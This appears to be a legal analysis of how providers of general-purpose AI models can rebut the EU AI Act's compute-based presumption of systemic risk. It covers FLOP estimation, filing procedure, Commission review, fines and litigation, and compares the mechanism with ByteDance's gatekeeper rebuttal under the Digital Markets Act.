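# Rebutting the presumption of systemic risk for general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

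## How a model comes to be presumed a systemic risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter V, which has applied since 2 August 2025, covers general-purpose AI models. These are the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators, and other companies build them into their own products. All providers of these models have basic duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable models have further duties because misuse or failure of such a model could harm a whole society, not only the model's users.

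The Act's first test for systemic risk is how much computation went into training the model. If training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), or ten trillion trillion single additions or multiplications, the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and classifies it as a model "with systemic risk". Under Article 52(2), the provider can submit a rebuttal arguing that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The European Commission then accepts or rejects the rebuttal, but there is no public record so far of it deciding one.

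### The terms in Article 3

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping before their market release. Article 3 also defines the provider as the person or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark.

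Companies cannot easily check whether a model has "significant generality", so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb: a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This threshold is a hundred times lower than the one for systemic risk. It is only indicative, so a model built to transcribe speech is not general-purpose if transcribing is all it does well, even if its training took more than 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

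Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities "recorded in the ...". The definition specifies no skill or test score, and the Commission does not read it as setting a fixed level, so the required level rises as the best models improve.

Under Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the model into the many products built on it. The European Commission's Q&A *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples from recital 110: easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control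 over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale.

The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without those capabilities should not be able to present it. But the Commission says in its questions and answers that some models below the state of the art may also pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps). The Act deals with such models by a separate route.

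### Two routes to the same status

The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page sets two conditions, and either is enough for classification as a model with systemic risk:

- The model has high-impact capabilities, which "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" such as benchmarks are to establish (Article 51(1)(a)).
- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII (Article 51(1)(b)).

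The presumption in Article 51(2) applies only to the first condition. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, and the model gains systemic-risk status without a Commission decision. The provider has to notify the Commission, but its extra duties begin when the model meets the condition, whether or not the Commission has replied.

Under the operative article of the EU AI Act, a model comes to be presumed a systemic risk in two steps. Its compute leads to a presumption about its capabilities, and those capabilities then lead to the status. Recital 111, which explains the law's purpose but imposes no duty of its own, leaves out the step about capabilities and refers to a presumption that the model is one "with systemic risks". The distinction matters to anyone drafting a rebuttal, because an argument that the model is weaker than its compute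 suggests belongs at the first step, while an argument that it is strong but harmless belongs at the second.

In the Act, designation is a Commission decision, chiefly the one under Article 51(1)(b), though people often call any model classified as having systemic risk "designated". Designation and the presumption have different consequences. When the Commission designates a model on the Annex XIII criteria, the systemic-risk duties begin when the provider learns of the decision. The provider can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give new reasons. A rebuttal under Article 52(2) is for contesting classification through the presumption.

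According to the European Commission, if a provider fails to notify it of a model when required, the Commission can still designate the model as posing a systemic risk. The provider's duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition for notification, and the provider can be fined.

A provider whose model is classified as posing systemic risk has additional duties to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

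### Why the law counts compute

The legislators cared about capability. In recital 111, they called training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", and they tied even that to the state of the art when the Act entered into force. They also conceded that the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after release, once people are using it, which would be late for a regime meant to catch problems early. Developers can estimate compute sooner, because they have to reserve chips before a large training run starts and so know roughly how much compute they will use.

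Compute is also a practical measure because it is typically proportional to a model's number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) multiplied by the amount of training data, so one figure covers both. The European Commission made this point when it set the lower, 10^23 criterion, and in the same paragraph called compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

Data from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, show how imperfectly training compute tracks capability. Many developers keep their training compute secret, so Epoch sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores. To test the method, it took models whose compute was known and estimated each one's compute using the others as a reference. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP,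 below the Act's threshold of 10^25, but scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-v2 scored like a model with more than four times its actual compute. Epoch limited its reference group to relatively efficient models, so the spread across all models is presumably wider.

The compute threshold will miss some capable models. It will probably also include some weak ones, since a developer could use 10^25 operations on poor data or a bad training recipe and end up with a mediocre model. Designation is meant for the capable models that the threshold misses, and the rebuttal is meant for the weak ones it includes. Recital 111 describes designation as a complement to the threshold.

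Critics would prefer the law to rely less on a single number. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, called the compute thresholds "unidimensional" and a significant shift from the Act's original technologically neutral approach. That description seems fair, but finding an alternative is difficult. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published six outside studies on compute, capabilities and reach as the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. One proposes measuring high-impact capabilities directly by taking a diverse set of existing benchmarks, using principal components analysis to reduce the scores to a few underlying dimensions, and identifying the models that rank with the most advanced. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another of the six, carries a disclaimer that its contents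 do not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

### Working out a model's compute

For many large language models the estimate takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens (the word fragments into which developers split text). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

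Take Llama 3.1 405B, an openly downloadable model from Meta. It has 405 billion parameters, and the usual figure for its training data is 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI also lists the model at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its parameter count and dataset size. This supports the inputs but doesn't independently check the formula. The model's training compute is nearly four times the threshold, which it would have crossed after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training. Llama-3 70B, a smaller model from the same family, stayed just under 10^25.

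The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. For other designs, the provider has to count the operations in each training pass and multiply by the number of passes. It can instead work from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one worked example, the European Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100 chip, and 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or a little over three weeks on 10,000 chips.

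Pre-training, the long first run on a mass of general data, is usually the largest item but not the only one. The legal measure is cumulative. Recital 111 adds synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and the Commission's general rule in the annex to the guidelines is that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The annex then draws some finer lines:

| | Counts | Need not count |
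|---|---|---|
| Training | Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the parameters | Recomputing intermediate values to save memory |
| Synthetic data | Generating data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer throws away | Generating data that is publicly accessible; failed experiments whose results the developer discards |
| Other models | Training of models whose weights go into this one, for example by merging | Training of the parent model in distillation; training of auxiliary models such as reward models |
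| Research and testing | | Evaluations, red-teaming, and exploratory research that only teaches the staff something |

Two of these lines can make counted compute a poor measure of capability. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate another, usually larger, one. The compute used to train the imitated model need not count, so the new model can gain much of a frontier model's ability while staying well under 10^25 FLOP. With private synthetic data, counted compute can instead overstate capability. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts.

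Providers may use any method of estimation, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% and document their assumptions. A 30% error would not affect whether Llama 3.1 405B is presumed a systemic risk, but it could matter for a model near the threshold. If the estimate is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, the true figure could be as high as 1.04 × 10^25. According to a study of training compute in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, compute is particularly difficult to estimate for complex architectures, and standard methods are needed.

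### How many models are over the line

In its latest published full count, Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thinks are below that level but cannot confidently rule out. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision and labels ten "speculative". It counts models worldwide, including ones that may never have reached the EU market, and does not count variants of the same base model separately.

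The count is also old. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives a figure of "over 30" as of June 2025 and reports that about two new models a month passed the threshold during 2024. The list of 33 omits xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI elsewhere gives as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The true number today must be higher, but it is hard to say by how much.

Forecasts show the number of models above the compute threshold rising steeply. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) considers a threshold ten times higher, 10^26. In its median scenario, around 30 notable models exceed that threshold by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. It concludes that any rule with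 a compute threshold must either work for a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission does this through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that changes non-essential parts of a law. No delegated act appears to have changed the 10^25 threshold so far, since it is still in the European Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated as at 27 July 2026.

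LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note from February that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, but not work on the systemic-risk criteria. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one.

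Article 3(64) currently compares a model with the most advanced models of the day, while Article 51(2) compares it with a compute threshold from 2023, when GPT-4 became the first model trained at that scale. A model just over the threshold has about a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute, yet the law still presumes that its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. Its provider would have an obvious argument for rebuttal, but it might not succeed, because better algorithms let newer models do more with the same compute.

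## The provision: what a provider files and how the Commission decides

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission once it knows that its model will cross the threshold. Article 52(2) allows the provider to argue in the same filing that the model is an exception, and Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject that rebuttal if it is insufficient.

### The wording of Article 52(2)

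The wording on the European Commission's *Article 52* page limits what a rebuttal can be in four ways. A provider may present, "with its notification", "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics".

A provider must notify the Commission, and if it wants to rebut the presumption, it must file the rebuttal with the notification. Article 52 has no provision for filing a rebuttal later, for instance after the finished model does badly in tests. Recital 112, as reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page, likewise places the rebuttal "in the context of that notification". A provider may therefore have to make its case before it has trained the model.

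The Act does not define "sufficiently substantiated". At a minimum, a provider has to supply evidence, not just assert that its model is weak or safe. The arguments also have to "demonstrate" that the model presents no systemic risk, which on its face means proving this rather than just casting doubt.

The European Commission takes "exceptionally" to mean that models above the threshold typically present systemic risks, though some may not. That assumption was natural when only a handful of models had crossed 10^25 FLOP. It is less natural now that more than 30 have, many of them much less capable than the best, and it will become even less natural if forecasts of 100 to 300 such models by the end of 2028 are right. But Article 52 does not cap the number of exceptions. "Exceptionally" seems to describe how a single model departs from the presumption, so a provider's rebuttal shouldn't fail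 merely because ten others could make the same argument.

The phrase "due to its specific characteristics" means the reason has to lie in the model. A narrow range of outputs or an unusual architecture could count. On a plain reading, the provider's small size, good record or plan to sell only to careful customers would not, because those are facts about the company. The Commission also refuses to count mitigations. An open licence does not help either. Under recital 112, a planned open-source release is a reason for earlier notice, since the necessary safety measures may be harder to implement once anyone can download the model.

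### Two grounds for a rebuttal

Article 52(2) applies to a model that "meets the condition referred to in Article 51(1), point (a)", which is having high-impact capabilities. The provider then has to show that the model presents no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement". Read literally, this means that the provider has already conceded that its model is among the most capable in the world and can argue only that it presents no systemic risk. A provider whose model lacks high-impact capabilities would have no basis for filing, even though such a model is the more obvious exception.

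The European Commission's guidelines avoid this result. Because the Act ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, a provider can show that its model lacks the risks by showing that it lacks the capabilities. The Commission considers this approach appropriate when the provider had to notify only because of the presumption and thinks the presumption is wrong for its model.

A rebuttal can therefore rest on either of two grounds:

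- **Capability:** despite its training compute, the model does not match the most advanced models.
- **Risk:** the model may well match the most advanced models, but for some other reason it does not present systemic risks.

In its general FAQ on the guidelines, the European Commission puts the same two arguments more plainly, saying that a provider may argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities "or that it does not present systemic risks for other reasons".

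The Commission's reading is probably right. Under Article 52(1), the notification has to include the information needed to show that "the relevant requirement has been met". If that requirement were high-impact capabilities, a provider with a weak model would have to prove in its notification that the model is among the best, and then deny it in the rebuttal. If the requirement is the compute threshold, the provider can show that the model meets it and still argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Recital 112 supports this reading, since it refers to requirements "that lead to the presumption". The word "presumed" does too, because it would be a strange choice for a flat rule that no provider could contest on capabilities.

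The main argument against the generous reading is that recitals cannot override an operative article, and that the article's words "although it meets that requirement" are hard to reconcile with denying that the model meets it. Only the Court of Justice can settle this. In the meantime, a provider can fairly safely rely on the capability ground, because under settled EU case law the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines without good reason. A challenge to the generous reading would have to come from an outsider objecting to an acceptance decision, and outsiders have limited rights to bring such cases.

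### What the provider files

The duty to notify can apply before training starts, for example when a company plans a training run of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Article 52(1) gives a provider two weeks from the moment when its model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate cumulative training compute before the large pre-training run begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, the provider has to notify. Otherwise, it should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute during and after training, in case later work takes the model over the threshold.

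The provider has to notify "without delay", and two weeks is the outer limit. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July, starts time periods under the AI Act on the working day after the event, so a provider that learns on a Friday that its model will cross the threshold starts counting on the Monday. The rule refers to time limits under the AI Act as a whole, although one could argue that it applies only to model evaluations and fines, which are the regulation's subject.

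For a model above the threshold, the notification should cover in particular:

1. The estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures. In this example that is 2.3 × 10^25, the same figure that the Commission uses as an illustration.
2. A description of how the provider made the estimate, including any approximations it used where it lacked precise information.

If the provider also files a rebuttal, it adds its arguments and evidence. If the rebuttal is based on the model's capabilities, these should include what the provider knows at that point about the capabilities the model has achieved or is expected to achieve.

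Under the guidelines, a company must also notify the Commission, as a separate trigger, if it modifies someone else's model, the original model has high-impact capabilities and the modification is large enough. According to the Commission's FAQ, a company becomes a provider through modification if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. A company that has to notify for this reason can also file a rebuttal with its notification.

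Providers submit documents to the AI Office through EU SEND, an online platform. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page lists notifications under "Art 51(2) and 52(2)" among the documents that must be submitted this way. This covers rebuttals, although the duty to notify is in Article 52(1). A provider's authorised representative in the EU can file on its behalf.

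The same page mentions a template and an accompanying "Explanatory Notice". These appear to be the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which concerns a different duty, to publish a summary of training data. The Commission does not seem to have published a template for notifications or rebuttals, so a provider has to work out from the guidelines how to structure its rebuttal.

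The July 2026 regulation also has rules on sending documents, which a cautious provider would follow whether or not they apply to rebuttals. Digital submissions need a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats like a handwritten one. The Commission counts a document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgement, and treats a file that won't open as not received, so filing on the last day of the two weeks is risky.

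The AI Office encourages informal cooperation with providers while they are still training their models, so a company considering a rebuttal could discuss it with the office's technical staff before filing.

### How the Commission decides

The provider bears the burden of producing evidence against the presumption, and if that evidence is thin or ambiguous, the presumption stands. The Commission does not have to prove that the model has high-impact capabilities, because the law already presumes that it does.

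Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider relying on the capability ground must present arguments that have enough evidence behind them and are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Article 52 doesn't contain the words "manifestly" or "calling into question". They do appear in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, and the EU courts have already interpreted them there.

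It isn't clear whether this standard is stricter or looser than the Act's own. Calling a presumption into question takes less than disproving it, so in that respect the guidelines require less than the Act's "demonstrate". But "manifestly" makes the standard stricter, because the doubt has to be plain. A provider whose model is slightly behind the leading models on some benchmarks and matches them on others would probably fail under either standard.

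The Commission offers no equivalent formula for the risk ground. A provider that relies on that ground has only the text of Article 52(2) as guidance, and has to demonstrate that a model with some of the strongest capabilities in the world presents no systemic risk.

Under Article 52(3), the Commission "shall reject" a provider's arguments where they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider was not able to demonstrate that its model does not present systemic risks. Because "and" joins these conditions, one could argue that the Commission need not reject a rebuttal that has good evidence behind it but falls short of proof. The wording looks like a drafting accident, since paragraph 2 requires both substantiation and demonstration. Paragraph 3 also does not cover successful rebuttals. The idea of an acceptance decision with its own legal effects comes from the guidelines.

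Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must respect the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In practice, it sends the provider a draft of the decision, and the provider can respond before the Commission adopts it. The provider can also see the Commission's file, except for confidential material and business secrets. The Commission must give reasons for its decision whether it accepts or rejects the rebuttal.

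These protections are real but general. The procedure for fines is much more detailed, as a comparison with the July 2026 regulation shows:

| | Rebuttal under Article 52(2) | Proceedings for a fine under Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| What the provider replies to | A draft rejection decision | Preliminary findings |
| Time to reply | No fixed minimum | At least 21 days |
| Length of the reply | No fixed limit | 50 pages, plus supporting annexes |
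| Access to the file | A general right, subject to confidentiality | A general right, with fuller access for named outside lawyers and experts |
| Time limit for the Commission | None | Five years from the conduct, with extensions |

A general rule in the regulation requires the Commission to consider a provider's ability to exercise its right to be heard whenever it sets a time limit under the AI Act. The Commission may extend the limit if the provider makes a reasoned request before it expires. A provider given a week to answer a draft rejection of its rebuttal could rely on this rule.

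The Commission may also want to test the model itself. The regulation lets it specify what access a provider must give for an evaluation, including access to source code, to the model's weights (its trained parameters) and to everything the provider's own employees can use. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. Article 52 does not mention evaluations as part of a rebuttal. But a model stays classified as one with systemic risk while its rebuttal is pending, so the Commission could plausibly use its evaluation powers then, including to check the provider's benchmark results.

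### No deadline for an answer

Article 52 requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks but sets no deadline for the Commission's decision, and it does not treat silence as acceptance. Article 41 of the Charter includes a right to a decision "within a reasonable time", which is vague. A provider that has waited too long could formally call on the Commission to act and, if two months pass without a response, go to court under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, though few companies would want to start their relationship with a new regulator this way.

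Staffing could make the wait longer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for its enforcement work and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI models by 2030. To assess a rebuttal about a model's capabilities, the Commission needs technical staff who can judge scaling forecasts and benchmark results, and the same people presumably have to supervise the frontier models.

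The delay costs the Commission little, because the model has systemic-risk status in the meantime. It can cost the provider a lot.

### What happens after a rejection

If the Commission rejects the rebuttal, it confirms that the model is one with systemic risk. According to the Commission, the provider's extra duties have applied since the model met the condition in Article 51(1)(a), and presenting arguments with the notification does not suspend them.

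Suppose a provider notifies the Commission in January and attaches a rebuttal, training passes 10^25 FLOP in April, and the Commission rejects the rebuttal in September. The provider has had to meet the systemic-risk duties since April. If it didn't meet them because it expected the Commission to accept its rebuttal, it was in breach for five months.

Even a strong rebuttal therefore doesn't relieve the provider of any obligations until the Commission accepts it, so a sensible provider prepares to comply while it waits. This adds a modest cost for a large company that already runs a safety programme for other models. A company whose only large model is the one in question has much less reason to file, because it may have built the whole compliance programme it hoped to avoid by the time the Commission decides.

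A provider whose rebuttal fails also has no express right to try again. Under Article 52(5), a provider can request reassessment only of a designation based on the Annex XIII criteria, not of a rejected rebuttal. This gap is strange, because a model that was close to the frontier when its provider notified the Commission may be far behind it two years later.

### Fines and court review

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

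Filing a rebuttal that fails is not an infringement. A provider risks infringing the Act if it doesn't notify the Commission at all, or if it neglects the systemic-risk duties while waiting for an answer. A provider that doesn't notify because it has privately decided that its model is not very capable is in the worst position, since it risks a fine and has missed the chance to make its argument under Article 52(2).

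The Commission can impose a fine up to five years after the conduct. If the conduct continues, as a failure to assess risks would, the five years start when it stops. Various steps by the Commission, including a simple request for information, restart the five-year period, up to a total of ten years. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, even before it opens proceedings for a fine, and these can include keeping a model off the market.

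A provider can challenge a rejection by bringing an action for annulment under Article 263 of the Treaty before the General Court, the EU court that hears most cases brought by companies. It has two months after the Commission notifies it of the decision, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. It can argue that the Commission misread the Act, made a manifest error in assessing the evidence, denied it a proper hearing or gave inadequate reasons. In technical matters, EU judges usually check whether the Commission considered the relevant evidence and reasoned coherently, and leave the technical judgement to the Commission. The provider can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

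Going to court does not suspend the rejection unless the court orders a suspension in interim proceedings. The model's status comes from the presumption in Article 51(2), which exists independently of the rejection decision. If the General Court annulled the rejection, the rebuttal would most likely go back to the Commission for a new decision, and the presumption would still apply in the meantime. The court has more power over fines, which it can cancel, reduce or increase.

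The limitation period for fines stops running while a case about the Commission's decision is pending, so a provider cannot avoid a fine by litigating until the period expires.

### Practice up to December 2026

The rules on rebuttals have hardly changed since they began to apply. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and added new bans. The Commission's consolidated online text of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus added or amended, and none of them are in Article 52. The Commission has promised to review its guidelines when experience or court rulings make it necessary, but it does not appear to have revised them since July 2025.

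The Commission has had the power to accept or reject rebuttals since 2 August 2025. It expected providers that were then training or planning models with systemic risk to notify it within two weeks, so the first rebuttals could have arrived by mid-August 2025. Its powers to demand information, evaluate models and impose fines came a year later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that enforcement began then. The Commission also announced there that the AI Office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, with model testing and evaluation among his tasks.

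The AI Office made its first formal requests for information that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq, a site that carries articles by law firms, dates them to 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents providers in their dealings with the AI Office. Alternatively, the requests may have gone out in batches.

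According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal dialogues with the AI Office. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an October news report, instead links the figure of more than 30 to safety and security measures, and adds that some of the companies were Chinese. The Commission has not named the recipients, and a request does not imply that a company has broken the law.

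Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, so the AI Office must have some view of which companies those are. He also infers from the requests that the office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. The office may well notice a company that trained a model above the threshold and never notified the Commission.

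Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have done so. An up-to-date list would let outsiders notice when a model known to be above the threshold was missing and ask whether the Commission had accepted a rebuttal. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decisions on rebuttals, so without the list outsiders have little evidence of whether it has accepted any.

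No pending, accepted or rejected rebuttal has become public, but this is only weak evidence that nobody has filed one. Providers have reason to keep quiet, since a rebuttal on the capability ground formally argues that the company's own model is behind its competitors'. The AI Office also prefers to work informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and reserves the Office's formal powers for cases where these are not enough. A company with a doubtful rebuttal could easily learn in such a dialogue that it would lose, and never file. It is also quite possible that most providers above the threshold would rather sign the Code of Practice than tell customers and investors that their flagship model is unremarkable.

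## The same test under the Digital Markets Act: ByteDance and others

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 EU regulation on large online platforms, places special obligations on "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms are so large that businesses depend on them to reach customers. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes certain size thresholds. The company can rebut this presumption under a provision worded nearly the same as Article 52(2) of the AI Act. Unlike the AI Act, the DMA already has a public record of accepted and rejected rebuttals. It also has one court judgment on what a rebuttal has to show, the General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024).

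Under Article 3 of the DMA, a gatekeeper has to meet three requirements, and the law presumes each of them from figures:

- **Significant impact on the EU market.** The company has an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It also offers the same service in at least three member states.
- **An important gateway between businesses and users.** One of its "core platform services", such as a search engine, browser or social network, has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
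- **An entrenched and durable position.** The service has passed those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

### The two texts side by side

| | DMA, Article 3(5) | AI Act, Article 52(2) and (3) |
|---|---|---|
| When the company files | "with its notification" | "with its notification" |
| What it files | "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" an exception | "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" an exception |
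| What it concedes | It meets all the thresholds | The model meets "that requirement", meaning high-impact capabilities |
| What it has to show | It does not satisfy the three requirements | The model does not present systemic risks |
| Where the reason must lie | The circumstances in which the service operates | The model's "specific characteristics" |
| When a rebuttal fails | The arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions | The arguments lack substantiation and the provider has not demonstrated the absence of systemic risk |
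| What the Commission does then | It "may" reject them | It "shall" reject them |
| Strong but inconclusive arguments | A market investigation | No provision |
| Deadline for the Commission | 45 working days | None |

The third row shows the cause of much of the trouble with Article 52(2). Under the DMA, a company accepts that it meets the numerical thresholds and disputes what the law presumes from them. The equivalent for an AI provider would be to accept that its model meets the compute threshold and dispute that it has high-impact capabilities, but the AI Act is worded so that the provider concedes the capabilities.

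The drafters may have borrowed the DMA's mechanism and fitted it badly to the AI Act, which has a further step from capabilities to systemic risk. If so, that supports the Commission's view that a provider may dispute its model's capabilities. This explanation seems more likely than that they changed the DMA's wording on purpose, because the AI Act presumes only the capabilities.

### How the formula entered the AI Act

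The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose AI models. Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council settled the rules on systemic risk in late 2023, more than a year after the EU adopted the DMA.

Algolia's *Article 52b*, an undated draft of the procedure, still has placeholders such as "Annex YY" but already contains the rebuttal in almost its final form. The main difference is that the model "meets the said requirements", where the final text has "that requirement". The draft gives no source for the wording, but it is fairly safe to infer that it came from the DMA, because the two laws share a distinctive string of words in the same order.

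The draft also lacks the word "manifestly". The negotiators either removed it earlier or never copied it. If they removed it on purpose, the Commission would find it harder to defend bringing the word back through its guidelines, but no known document establishes whether they did.

### What ByteDance argued

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, notified the Commission and filed a rebuttal on 3 July 2023. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, and ByteDance replied a week later. On 5 September, the Commission rejected the rebuttal and designated the company as a gatekeeper.

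ByteDance then sued in the General Court, where it did not dispute that it met the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the required number, and the company's market value was far above €75 billion. Its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, and according to Mondaq's *First DMA Ruling* it was the only gatekeeper that did not meet the revenue test.

On the first requirement, ByteDance argued that its market value came mainly from China and was a poor measure of its impact in Europe. The General Court replied that the threshold concerns a company's global value, and that ByteDance could spend money made in China on growing in Europe. ByteDance could have tried to show that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, but it produced no such evidence, and TikTok's rapid growth in the EU suggested the opposite.

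ByteDance had more success with its argument about low EU turnover. The Commission had dismissed the figure as irrelevant, and the court held that this was an error of law, because low turnover could support a rebuttal in combination with other evidence. But the court was not persuaded by any of ByteDance's other evidence on this requirement, so the error did not change the result.

Most of the dispute was about whether TikTok is an important gateway. ByteDance had four arguments:

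- **It has no ecosystem.** Meta and Alphabet run families of connected services that reinforce each other, and ByteDance claimed that it did not. The court found that ByteDance had merely asserted this, although it knew its own services best and could easily have described how they relate. In any case, TikTok had reached about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram within a few years, so the lack of an ecosystem had not held it back.
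- **Its users also use other networks.** About 82% of TikTok's users were also on Instagram and 77% on Facebook. The court pointed out that this is normal for social networks. If it were enough for a rebuttal, practically no social network could be a gatekeeper, even though the DMA expressly covers them. ByteDance's figures also did not show how much time people spent on each network.
- **It is smaller than its rivals.** The court did not think that half the size of Facebook was small, especially as TikTok was still growing.
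- **Advertisers spend little on it.** The Commission had again wrongly called this irrelevant. But businesses also reach people on TikTok through ordinary videos and deals with influencers, and ByteDance had no evidence on those. Its figures on business engagement covered only a small proportion of TikTok's business users.

On the third requirement, ByteDance argued that its position could not be entrenched because Meta's Reels and Alphabet's Shorts had copied TikTok's format and grown quickly. It added that many users and advertisers had left. The court answered that more had joined than left, and that a position can be entrenched without being unassailable. The challenge from Meta and Alphabet also proved little, because both were already gatekeepers and the DMA is also meant to let companies that are not gatekeepers compete.

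According to Mondaq, ByteDance filed "additional" arguments about the DMA's policy objectives. The court agreed with the Commission that these did not count, because they did not relate directly to the thresholds.

### What "manifestly" means

ByteDance argued that doubts, or evidence that looks sound at first sight, should be enough to trigger an investigation. The General Court disagreed, inferring from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" that the standard of proof is high. The company's arguments must be capable of showing "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are open to question.

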